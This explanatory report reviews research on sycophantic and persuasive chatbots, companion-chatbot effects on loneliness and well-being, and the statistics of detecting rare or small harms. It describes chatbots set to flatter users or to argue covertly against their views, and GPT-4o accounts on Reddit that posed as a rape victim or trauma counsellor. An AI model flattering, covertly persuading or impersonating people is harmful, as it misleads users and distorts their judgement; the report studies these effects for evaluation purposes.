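Confidence rose by 9.5 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot's examples fitted the guess, and by 5.4 points with the ordinary chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points when the examples contradicted the guess and by 56.8 when they were random. Most people in the random group were right to be less confident, since about 70 percent of them still hadn't found the rule.

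The confidence results fit the theory well, but the discovery results fit it less clearly. The difference in discovery rates between examples that fitted the guess and examples that contradicted it, 8.4 against 14.1 percent, could be due to chance. The gap between the ordinary chatbot and random examples is much too large to be due to chance, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. People in the random group were the most likely to leave before the final rating, at 16 percent. Even if a similar share gave no final guess and all of them would have failed, the random group's discovery rate would still be about 25 percent.

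Batista and Griffiths conclude that the ordinary chatbot was equivalent to the one told to confirm people's guesses. That claim is weak for discovery, because their test counted any difference smaller than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, and that margin is twice the ordinary chatbot's success rate. The puzzle is also unlike most beliefs that matter to people, because their friendships and politics don't depend on a rule about even numbers.

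### Is it the flattery or the facts?

Sycophantic replies often combine praise with a biased choice of facts, and experiments can separate the two. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Some participants talked to a chatbot that validated their views, others talked to one that challenged them, and a control group chatted about owning cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*).

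The agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones did the opposite. People who talked to an agreeable chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. In the third experiment, the researchers tested two versions of each type of chatbot, one that supplied facts and one that only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main cause of the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

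These chatbots had instructions to agree or disagree. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) points out that the standard models in the same research had no detectable effect on political attitudes. The experiments therefore show what strong sycophancy can do, but not that an ordinary chatbot makes its users more extreme.

A study of spoken conversation provides similar evidence about flattery. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The 616 participants included a control group who recorded their own views without an AI. The researchers told some versions of the model to hold one of the two positions, but told none to persuade.

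On an 11-point scale, the model assigned the position that feminism had not gone far enough moved people 0.96 points towards that view, and the model assigned the opposite position moved them 0.38 points the other way. The model with no assigned position still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", possibly because of GPT-4o's own leanings. If so, a chatbot can shift opinions in a consistent direction even if nobody chose that direction.

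An AI judge found sycophancy in 98 percent of the conversations with no assigned position and about 87 percent of those with one. Sycophancy was not associated with any change in opinion, but people felt that a sycophantic model agreed with them more and was more pleasant and persuasive. This is weaker evidence than the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, because the researchers did not assign sycophancy at random. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked it, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

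### Suggestions that finish the sentence

A writing assistant has even less need to argue, because it only offers to complete the user's text. In Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that the researchers had secretly set to favour one side. It offered to continue their text about a second and a half after they paused.

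Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as those writing alone. They wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5 percent whole from the assistant, so most were not just accepting everything to finish quickly.

The writers' own opinions shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The shift was about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. The writers might have picked up these views just by reading new arguments, which this experiment could not rule out.

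A later study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested that explanation. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments, which involved 2,582 people. In the first, participants wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who wrote with the AI's live suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing unaided, which had a smaller effect.

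The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent who accepted no suggestions. These people chose to ignore the assistant, so they may have differed from the control group to begin with. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagree with an assistant accept fewer of its suggestions, so this difference would probably make a shift towards the assistant's view look smaller.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured opinions weeks before the writing task, on topics including the death penalty and fracking. Participants with the assistant moved from their earlier positions towards its side, while the control group did not. Warning people about the bias beforehand, or telling them immediately afterwards, did not reduce the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped". In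 Orchinik and Rand's experiments on political conversations, by contrast, a general warning cut the AI's influence by about half.

One possible reason is that suggestions arrive while the writer is still thinking. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people while showing them a replay of their writing sessions. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one said of the moment a suggestion appeared. "I'm reading the sentence." People then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, which is easier than thinking of a point of their own. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

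The writers felt in full control because they could always delete the suggested text. Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that people who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even in their own words. The writers' own choice of topic may explain part of this link, since the assistant continued whatever they had begun.

### Why satisfied users are not evidence of safety

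Users often don't notice such influence, so a company may not hear complaints about it. In the 2023 writing experiment, only 10 percent of people noticed an imbalance when the assistant shared their opinion, and 30 percent when it opposed them. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of participants in the later study called the biased suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Rathje and colleagues' participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

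Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared users' ratings with a model's reliability. They used four versions of GPT-5.4 mini: the ordinary model, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one, and an objective one told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. In a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with the right answer 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary model and 9 percent for the strongly sycophantic version.

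The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, participants rated the objective version 3.66 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They also found the objective version less satisfying than every other version and trusted it less than the ordinary model. Ratings of the ordinary model and the strongly sycophantic one did not differ significantly, despite the large gap in reliability.

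The versions also did not differ detectably in how often people changed their opinions, which happened in about 37 percent of discussions. People lost confidence in 14 percent of discussions with the objective version, which they liked least, and in 4 percent of those with the ordinary model. Losing confidence was an improvement if they had been overconfident.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on separate questions, not in these discussions, so the ratings don't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. The instructions they gave the model changed its manner as well as its willingness to agree, and participants may have disliked the manner.

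Low satisfaction is not a reliable sign of honesty either. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic as less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. Sycophancy can therefore raise or lower approval, depending on how much there is and what the user is trying to do. A company that trains its model to earn high ratings may unintentionally make it more sycophantic, and the same ratings would then make the result look like a success.

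### When agreement helps

Some validation is good for people. Someone who blames herself for a partner's cruelty may need to hear that she did nothing wrong, and if that is true, the reply corrects a false belief. The same reply would distort the judgement of someone who had been the cruel partner. A reader of the transcript often can't tell which partner wrote the message, because the chatbot was given only one side of the story.

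Support can also be valuable apart from any change in belief. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral AI and rated its support for their emotions and self-esteem separately from the information it gave. As the title indicates, any such benefit may have a downside over longer use.

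A chatbot may be able to be both kind and accurate. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, opinions became more extreme mainly because of one-sided facts rather than validation, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warm tone made no detectable difference. A chatbot could therefore sympathise with a user after a quarrel and still describe how the other person might see it.

### Compared with what?

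Whether an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot does harm also depends on what people would do without it. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 Americans decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger, how to invest or how to estimate a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or spent up to four minutes talking to an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

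The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. But talking to it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with deciding alone. On questions with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 percent expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

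Sycophancy may still have done harm, because the more sycophantic chatbot brought people's views together less than the ordinary one did. Its effect could not be distinguished from that of having no conversation. The likely explanation is that even a biased adviser mentions some points the user had missed. Batista and Griffiths's model leaves this out, because its chatbot offers only examples that fit the user's guess.

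Participants had formed their leanings only minutes earlier, about small sums or imaginary problems, so the result may not extend to disputes such as family quarrels, where people may defend their side much harder. When a decision depends on personal values, moving closer to other people's views is not necessarily an improvement.

A control group that decides alone shows whether people are better off with the chatbot than without it. A developer deciding how to train a model also needs to compare it with a less sycophantic version, because people can be better off with the model than without it but worse off than they would be with that version. The comparison with people who decide alone is also fair only if users would otherwise have done the same. Someone who would have asked a friend might have heard much the same flattery.

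A chatbot that always disagrees is a poor control for studying sycophancy, because it also chooses its points based on what the user thinks. The random examples in the number puzzle come closer to a fair control, since they did not depend on the participant's guess. For ordinary questions, researchers could remove the user's opinion from the question, give it to the same model, and show the answer to a second group of users.

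## What happens to people over weeks and months of use?

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure people's views within minutes of a single conversation. They can't show what happens to someone who uses a chatbot every day and could encounter the same slant dozens of times without noticing. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied this in an eight-week field experiment with 3,160 people.

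He randomly assigned them to three groups. The first used a chatbot he had built to argue covertly against each user's initial view of a certain economic policy whenever the policy came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, and then had one conversation that openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift from the single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts amount to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate how much AI persuasion threatens democracy, because they put people into openly persuasive conversations, which a chatbot can't force on its users.

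The result is good evidence against the fear that a slanted chatbot could covertly change most of its users' minds in two months. But the average doesn't show how strongly the covert arguments affected the people who encountered them, and many people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The average would be 0.034 SD if the subject came up for everyone and moved each person by 0.034 SD, or if it came up for only one participant in ten and moved each of those people by 0.34 SD.

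The average over all users is the right figure for an election, since it already accounts for how seldom people talk about policy, but it could be far too low for someone who asks a chatbot about politics every evening. Counting the relevant exchanges in each person's chats would help distinguish these possibilities, although people who raise the subject often may also hold firmer views about it.

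The estimate also has a margin of error, about 0.085 SD either way for a simple comparison of two groups, assuming the three groups were equal in size and nobody dropped out. Adjusting for people's original views would narrow it. By this rough calculation, the true effect of covert persuasion could be zero or as high as 0.12 SD, which is still only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

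The timing probably favoured the open conversation. It came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade, while any effect the covert chatbot had in the first week had probably partly faded by the eighth. The experiment also compared a slanted chatbot with an ordinary one, so it can't show how using an ordinary chatbot, rather than none, changes people's views.

Other evidence suggests that an ordinary chatbot has little influence on political views. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models told to argue for a side moved people's opinions, while models that only provided information had no detectable effect. The second result was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. But in the spoken conversations about feminism, GPT-4o shifted opinions slightly even when it had no position to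 defend.

### How weekly effects add up

People may use a chatbot for much longer than eight weeks, which is already long for an experiment. How much the later months matter depends on how quickly each week's influence fades, as a simple model shows.

Suppose each week of use shifts someone's views by an amount *d*, and a share *r* of the accumulated shift lasts from one week to the next. The total shift is *d* after one week, *d* + *rd* after two, and *d* + *rd* + *r*²*d* after three. After *n* weeks it is *d*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*). The total approaches a ceiling of *d*/(1 − *r*), at which each week's new shift only replaces what has faded.

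A weekly shift of 0.02 SD would be too small for almost any experiment to detect, but it could add up. If 80 percent of the accumulated effect carries over from one week to the next, the total reaches 0.08 SD after eight weeks and can never exceed 0.10 SD. If 95 percent carries over, the total reaches 0.13 SD after eight weeks, but the ceiling is 0.40 SD, which is more than the effect of Kalla's open conversation. The two cases are indistinguishable after one week, and after eight they differ by only 0.05 SD, which is within the rough margin of error for a study of Kalla's size.

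Experiments that follow up with participants give some idea of the real survival rate. Hackenburg and colleagues still found 36 to 42 percent of a conversation's effect after a month. If the effect fades by the same proportion each week, about 80 percent of it survives from one week to the next (0.8^4.3 ≈ 0.38, with 4.3 weeks in a month), which points towards the lower ceiling.

But the effect may not fade at a constant rate. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with debaters and canvassers, about 15 percent of the AI's effect was left after five to ten months. If the effect had shrunk by 20 percent each week, less than 1 percent would have been left after five months. People may soon forget most of what a chatbot told them but remember a small part for much longer.

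The table adds this third possibility, on the assumption that 15 percent of each week's shift never fades and the rest shrinks by about a quarter every week. This assumption fits both the one-month figure and the later one.

| How the effect fades | After 1 week | After 8 weeks | After 1 year | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent survives each week | 0.02 SD | 0.08 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD |
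| 95 percent survives each week | 0.02 SD | 0.13 SD | 0.37 SD | 0.40 SD |
| 15 percent lasts, the rest fades quickly | 0.02 SD | 0.08 SD | 0.22 SD | None |

The top and bottom rows match after eight weeks, but after a year one total is more than twice the other. The 15 percent figure is very uncertain, since the true value could be anywhere from about 3 to 26 percent. An effect that lasts five to ten months may also still disappear later.

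The same arithmetic applies to Kalla's result. If 80 percent of an effect remains after each week, a shift of 0.034 SD after eight weeks is already five sixths of its ceiling of 0.04 SD, and years more of covert persuasion would add almost nothing. If 95 percent remains, the ceiling is about 0.10 SD. With the same slow fading, a shift of 0.12 SD, the top of the rough range, would eventually reach about 0.35 SD, nearly as much as the effect of one open conversation. The experiment makes that outcome look unlikely, but it was too short to rule it out.

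In real life the weekly shift wouldn't stay constant, and it could grow if people came to trust the chatbot more. Researchers could learn a good deal about both the weekly shift and the survival rate by surveying people every week during use and then for some months after the chatbot stops arguing. The surveys would show how fast the effect builds up and how much of it lasts.

### Loneliness and well-being

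Months of use could also change how people feel and how they get on with others, especially if they treat the chatbot as a friend. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either texting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games.

Participants answered four surveys during the three weeks about how often they had feelings such as "I am no longer close to anyone" and how satisfied they were with what they did with other people. Talking to Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. The word games made a good comparison because they took a similar amount of time and also involved words on a screen. With only about 90 people in each group, however, the study could easily have missed a change of 0.2 SD in either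 direction.

Participants who most wanted company tended to see Replika as more human, for instance by agreeing that it "has consciousness of itself". Those who saw it as more human reported that it affected their social lives more. Guingrich and Graziano think this may be a cause for concern, since many people want more company.

The link between how human Replika seemed to users and its impact on their relationships is weaker evidence of harm than it sounds. The researchers asked participants how harmful or helpful the chatbot had been to their relationships and measured impact as the distance from the neutral answer, so someone who found it very helpful scored the same as someone who found it very harmful. The researchers also didn't randomly vary how human the chatbot seemed, so the link may exist because people who enjoyed the conversations were more inclined both to see a mind in Replika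 and to credit it with changing their lives.

Guingrich and Graziano point out that only one of several earlier studies of chatbot use over three to five weeks had a control group. The others cannot show whether people would have been better off without a chatbot. They include a four-week OpenAI and MIT trial by Fang and colleagues (2025). Guingrich and Graziano cite this trial as evidence that people can become attached to companion chatbots beyond the ordinary use of technology, but they also cite two studies as evidence against this.

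A trial with students shows why the control group matters. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions to use a well-being app called Flourish or to wait for it. Both groups became less lonely over the six weeks, probably because students make friends as the semester goes on, and loneliness fell only somewhat faster among the students who had the app. Without a control group, the app would have looked responsible for the whole improvement.

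Students with the app also felt a stronger sense of belonging and reported more positive feelings. The gap in positive feelings was 0.23 SD after four weeks and 0.33 SD after six. If that growth was not due to chance, six weeks was too short to show where the benefit would level off, just as eight weeks may be too short to show where a harm would. The app had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, stress or negative feelings in general.

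Flourish differs from a companion chatbot in ways that could explain the better results. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks how students feel, then suggests activities such as keeping a journal, taking a walk or complimenting someone. Students spent about 5 to 20 minutes a week on it, compared with at least 70 minutes for people in the Replika trial. Cachia and colleagues suspect that loneliness fell partly because the app encouraged students to approach other people.

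The benefits may also be smaller than they appear. The students on the waiting list were given nothing in place of the app, so some of the app users' gain could come from feeling supported by a study, or from telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. Most of the significant results only narrowly passed the usual statistical threshold, and the researchers tested about a dozen outcomes, so one or two could be due to chance. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes the app and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares in it. The other three, who led recruitment and data collection, reported no conflict of interest.

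Neither trial supports a general claim that chatbots are good or bad for people. Neither focused on those who may be most at risk, the people who choose a companion for themselves and spend hours with it. Participants in the Replika group didn't have to want a digital friend to take part, and many probably wouldn't have kept using one for three weeks without being paid.

### A year with AI companions

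Following people who have chosen a companion avoids that problem but creates a new one. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, partners and mentors, and about a year later 439 of them answered a second survey. The researchers asked how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for company, how much they confided in them, and how well their lives were going.

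People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended later to rely on them more for company and to tell them more about themselves. They were also more likely to be using Character.AI a year later. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. This increase leaves out people who gradually lost interest and stopped, so it overstates how far the typical user's relationship develops.

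The study found only a small association behind its subtitle's claim that sustained AI companionship "predicts lower well-being". Each additional SD of chatbot use at the start was associated with well-being 0.02 to 0.03 SD lower a year later. This link ran only through later use. People who used chatbots heavily at the start tended to still do so a year later, and people who used them heavily at that point tended to be less happy. Once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and later use, early use had no significant direct link with well-being a year later.

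Zhang and colleagues propose that chatbots lower well-being by replacing human company. At the second survey, chatbot use that was one standard deviation (SD) more intensive was associated with 0.17 SD less time spent with people in person, and each additional SD of time in person was associated with about 0.14 SD higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives an estimated effect of about −0.02 SD on well-being through this replacement. Once the researchers accounted for time with other people, the remaining link between chatbot use and well-being was no longer significant.

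The calculation gives the same result whichever way the causes run. The researchers measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so we can't tell from the answers which changed first. Someone who becomes depressed may stop seeing friends and then turn to a chatbot. In that case, the chatbot would not have caused the person's loneliness and might even be making it easier to bear.

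People decide for themselves how much to use a chatbot, and this *self-selection* can produce the whole pattern even if chatbots have no effect. Imagine 1,000 users who all start the year with a well-being score of 6 out of 10. During the year, 200 of them go through a divorce, a bereavement or the loss of a job, and their scores fall to 4, while the other 800 stay at 6. Suppose 150 of the 200 become heavy users, as do 200 of the other 800. Heavy users then average 5.1 and light users 5.8, although the chatbot has neither helped nor harmed anyone.

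Zhang and colleagues adjusted for people's well-being at the start, which removes differences that already existed but not the effect of later events, such as a divorce six months on. Another worry is that nearly two thirds of the original group didn't answer the second survey, and those who had the best or worst year may have been the least likely to reply.

The study is good evidence that intense use tends to continue and that people who keep it up see others less and are slightly less happy, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot is the cause. Researchers could use random assignment here too, by paying a randomly chosen half of existing users to stop for a month and checking whether they spend more time with friends than the other half. The participants would be people who really want a companion, but the experiment would measure the effect of giving one up, which may hurt even someone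 who would have been better off never starting.

### Why hasn't AI persuasion shown up in public life?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterms of November 2026 and in foreign propaganda, and found almost none. In the laboratory, though, AI changed more minds than champion debaters did, and if that carried over to public life, we might expect to see the effects in elections.

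He reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements and that Republicans, who accounted for about 90 percent of the spending, lost heavily. If the advertisements had won over voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT described five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

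The election result is weak evidence about conversations with AI. Viewers can't raise objections to an advertisement made with AI the way they could in a conversation. Republicans might also have lost by more without the spending, and many other things could have contributed to their defeat.

One campaign that used chatbots to text voters told reporters that only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied, and that between 10 and 20 percent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Participants in experiments, by contrast, have agreed to pay attention. Tadepalli adds that participants may hold their opinions loosely and that they treat the AI as a source they can trust.

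A rough calculation shows how a chatbot can have a strong effect in the laboratory but a weak one in a campaign. Suppose it texts a million voters and 17,000 reply. If they were as easy to persuade as the people in Kalla's open conversation, the gain among them would be 21 percentage points, or about 3,600 people. That is less than 0.4 percent of the voters contacted, and a choice between parties is probably harder to change than an opinion on one economic policy.

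Simon makes the same point about attention and adds that established views are hard to change. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter won over, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those rates, $1 million would win over about 13,000 to 21,000 voters with AI and 10,000 without it. That difference would matter to a campaign manager, but it is far from the mass manipulation many people fear.

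Linch (2026) is more cautious in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world*, an article for the research organisation Forethought. He places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional in persuasiveness, and says he gives more weight to his impression of its real-world effects than to the experiments. But he says it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive AI now is, partly because researchers can't ethically let a model lie and threaten as a fraudster would.

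One of Linch's examples shows what can happen without those limits. Researchers in Zurich covertly ran GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. According to Linch, its accounts ranked with the top 2 percent of human users at changing minds. Some posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. This happened outside the laboratory, but it fits the explanation about attention, because people who post on that forum have asked others to argue with them.

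The writers also mean different things by persuasion. Tadepalli limits himself to AI that directly tells people things. Linch includes building relationships and capturing attention, which makes the lack of attention a much smaller obstacle, because an assistant or companion already has a user who comes back every day and doesn't have to interrupt strangers as a campaign does. Kalla's experiment is better evidence about that situation than any election, because its covert chatbot argued with people who were already using it. The small shift he found supports the sceptics, at least for one policy over eight weeks.

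The absence of visible effects is evidence against large effects, but much weaker evidence against small ones. If chatbots could reliably move a whole electorate by ten points, some campaign would probably have done it by now, and the result would be hard to miss. But if a third of voters used a chatbot that moved them one point towards a party, the result would shift by a third of a point, which nobody could detect from polls that were wrong by four points. The record of foreign propaganda is similarly incomplete, since OpenAI can only describe the operations it has caught.

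Effects can also stay hidden because chatbots give different people different answers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that most audits of political answers ignore what a chatbot remembers about its user. Just before the midterms, the centre had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with the memory feature on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated how far each answer favoured either party. The repeated questions let the researchers separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation between answers. This design can reveal a slant that an audit with a new account would miss, but it doesn't measure how the answers affect voters.

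If remembering details about users led a chatbot to agree with whatever each one already thought, it could increase Democrats' and Republicans' confidence in their views by the same amount. Neither party would gain votes, so election results alone would not reveal the effect. Kalla's covert chatbot, by contrast, always argued against the user's original view. Repeating the eight-week experiment with a chatbot that covertly takes the user's side would test the influence that a sycophantic model is more likely to have.

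## How small, rare or severe a harm can an experiment detect?

A well-designed experiment can still miss a real harm if too few people take part. Its *power* is the chance that it will give a statistically significant result when a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, so they accept a one in five chance of missing an effect of that size.

### Small effects

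To reach 80 percent power, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² people, where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The reasoning, which *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* sets out as an equation, goes like this for two groups of *n* people:

1. Even if the chatbot has no effect, the averages of the two groups will differ a little by luck. The typical size of this difference, its *standard error*, is √(2/*n*) SD, or 0.1 SD with 200 people in each group.
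2. At the usual 5 percent level, a result counts as significant only if the measured difference is at least 1.96 standard errors. Luck alone produces one that large in only 5 percent of experiments.
3. A real effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this test only half the time, since luck lowers the measured difference as often as it raises it. To pass 80 percent of the time, the effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all.
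4. The smallest effect the experiment can reliably detect is therefore *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*). Solving for *n* gives 2 × 2.8²/*d*², which is 15.7/*d*².

Lehr's *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared* (1992) rounds the figure to 16 for quick estimates. Because *d* is squared, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. Detecting the 0.36 SD effect that Kalla measured after one openly persuasive conversation requires about 120 people in each group, but detecting the 0.034 SD effect he measured after eight weeks of covert persuasion requires about 13,600.

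Researchers can cut these numbers by measuring people's beliefs before the experiment, because much of the variation that obscures the effect was already there at the start. If the earlier answers explain 75 percent of the variation in the final ones, about 3,400 people per group are enough to detect an effect of 0.034 SD. That requires a correlation of about 0.87 between the two sets of answers, so the questionnaire has to be reliable. Measuring beforehand doesn't help when everyone would give the same answer, as in the tablets experiment, where all the patients were taking their tablets at the start.

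An experiment that is too small for the effect being studied will usually miss it, and will exaggerate it when it does detect it. With 1,000 people per group and no earlier answers from them, researchers would have only about a 12 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD. To be statistically significant, the measured difference would have to be at least 0.088 SD, more than two and a half times the real effect.

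A result of "no significant effect" therefore means little unless it is reported with the largest effect the data still allow. Suppose two experiments both measure a difference of zero. With 50 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.39 to 0.39 SD, so the chatbot could still have a larger effect than Kalla's open conversation. With 5,000 people in each group, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.04 SD, which is consistent only with a very small effect.

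Costello and colleagues report intervals for their null results. They compared how far GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in conspiracy theories with how far it lowered it. The difference was about 1.5 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 4.0, so they could rule out a difference of more than about 4 points.

Even a very small average effect can matter if enough people use the system. The shift of 1 percentage point in Kalla's experiment would amount to 500,000 people in a country with 50 million voters.

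A small shift also moves some people past a dangerous threshold. Suppose beliefs follow a bell curve and only people at least 2 SD above the initial average, about 2.3 percent, act dangerously. If a chatbot raises everyone's belief by 0.034 SD, the share above the threshold rises to almost 2.5 percent, or about 190,000 more people among 100 million users. To detect that increase by counting people above the threshold, researchers would need about 100,000 participants in each group, more than seven times as many as they need to detect the shift in the average.

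### Rare harms

Some harms, such as a psychotic episode, may affect only a few users in 10,000. Suppose researchers follow 10,000 chatbot users for a year and find no cases. If the true rate were 3 in 10,000 or higher, they would find no cases at most about 5 percent of the time, so they can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. In general, when a study finds no cases among *n* people, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. On a service with 100 million users, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would still mean 30,000 cases a year.

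Most serious harms also happen to people who don't use chatbots, so researchers have to show that the harm is more common with the chatbot than without it. Suppose the chatbot doubles the yearly risk from 1 to 2 in 10,000. For rare events, the number of people needed in each group is about 7.84 (2.8²) times the sum of the two rates, divided by the square of their difference. That gives 7.84 × 0.0003/0.0001², or about 235,000 people per group.

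The two groups would need about 470,000 people in total, about six times as many as took part in the three experiments by Hackenburg and Tappin's team, the largest on AI persuasion. Even then, the comparison would depend on about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. If a dozen people with the condition stopped answering surveys because they were ill, the result could change.

A harm that affects only one type of person, such as lonely teenagers, is even harder to detect. That subgroup alone must then contain the required number of participants, so if one participant in ten belongs to it, the experiment has to be ten times as large. If the researchers don't know in advance who is at risk, they may test many subgroups, and some will show an effect by chance. If they test 20 separate groups at the 5 percent significance level and none has a real effect, the chance of at least one false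 alarm is 64 percent. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 percent by the number of tests, but each of the 20 groups then needs almost twice as many people.

A model can also become outdated before a long study of it ends. Linch says that academic research lags well behind AI development and that, before June 2026, persuasion studies had looked only at models from 2024 and 2025. Researchers running a year-long study can keep participants on the original model, but few other people may still use it by the end. If they instead let participants switch to each new version, they can't tell which version caused an effect.

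### Harms too serious to cause on purpose

Even with unlimited participants, researchers could not test the worst harms directly, because that would mean causing them. Ethical rules also limit how they can study milder harms.

Researchers usually start with informed consent, which means that people learn about the risks before agreeing to take part. This is harder in persuasion research than in a drug trial, because people who know that a chatbot is meant to persuade them may become more guarded, while a drug can still work on a patient who knows what it is for. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people in the UK talked to the same persuasive chatbot but received different information about it. Telling people that it was meant to persuade them reduced its effect, so researchers who explain everything in advance will measure a weaker effect than secret persuasion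 would have.

Many researchers therefore hide the exact purpose until the end. The misinformation researchers Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, cited in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, accept some deception of this kind but say that participants must know from the start that they are in a study. Researchers must also get explicit consent to use participants' data and take steps to avoid harming them.

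Researchers can run studies without any consent in rare cases. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst gives four conditions. The study must carry no more risk than daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge must justify waiving consent. The researchers must also tell people as soon as possible what happened and why, and let them withdraw their data. Hurst adds that a study inside a community needs permission from whoever is responsible for that community, such as a school's administration.

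Telling participants the truth afterwards is called *debriefing*. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a mandatory quiz that helped check that people understood the funds and supplements were invented. The corrections Costello and colleagues gave after their conspiracy experiments left average belief lower than at the start.

However, an average below the starting point doesn't guarantee that everyone recovered, and the result covers only the theory each person had discussed. The conversations that promoted one theory had also raised belief in other conspiracy theories. Debriefing can correct a false belief, but it can't undo harm the belief has already caused, such as a stroke in a patient who was misled about blood pressure tablets.

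Researchers often exclude the people most at risk in order to protect them, for example by screening out children or anyone in a mental health crisis. This can hide the harm completely. Suppose 2 percent of a chatbot's users are already severely depressed, and the chatbot worsens their condition by 0.5 SD but has no effect on anyone else. An experiment that excludes them will correctly find no effect on its participants. If they take part but the researchers look only at the average effect across all participants, that effect is 0.01 SD, and detecting it takes about 157,000 people per group.

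Researchers can also measure mild harms and infer serious ones from them. Akbulut and colleagues do this partly because slight harm to many individuals could add up to serious harm to a society. But the inference may fail, because someone who stakes a $1 bonus on a chatbot's advice may be much more careful with a pension.

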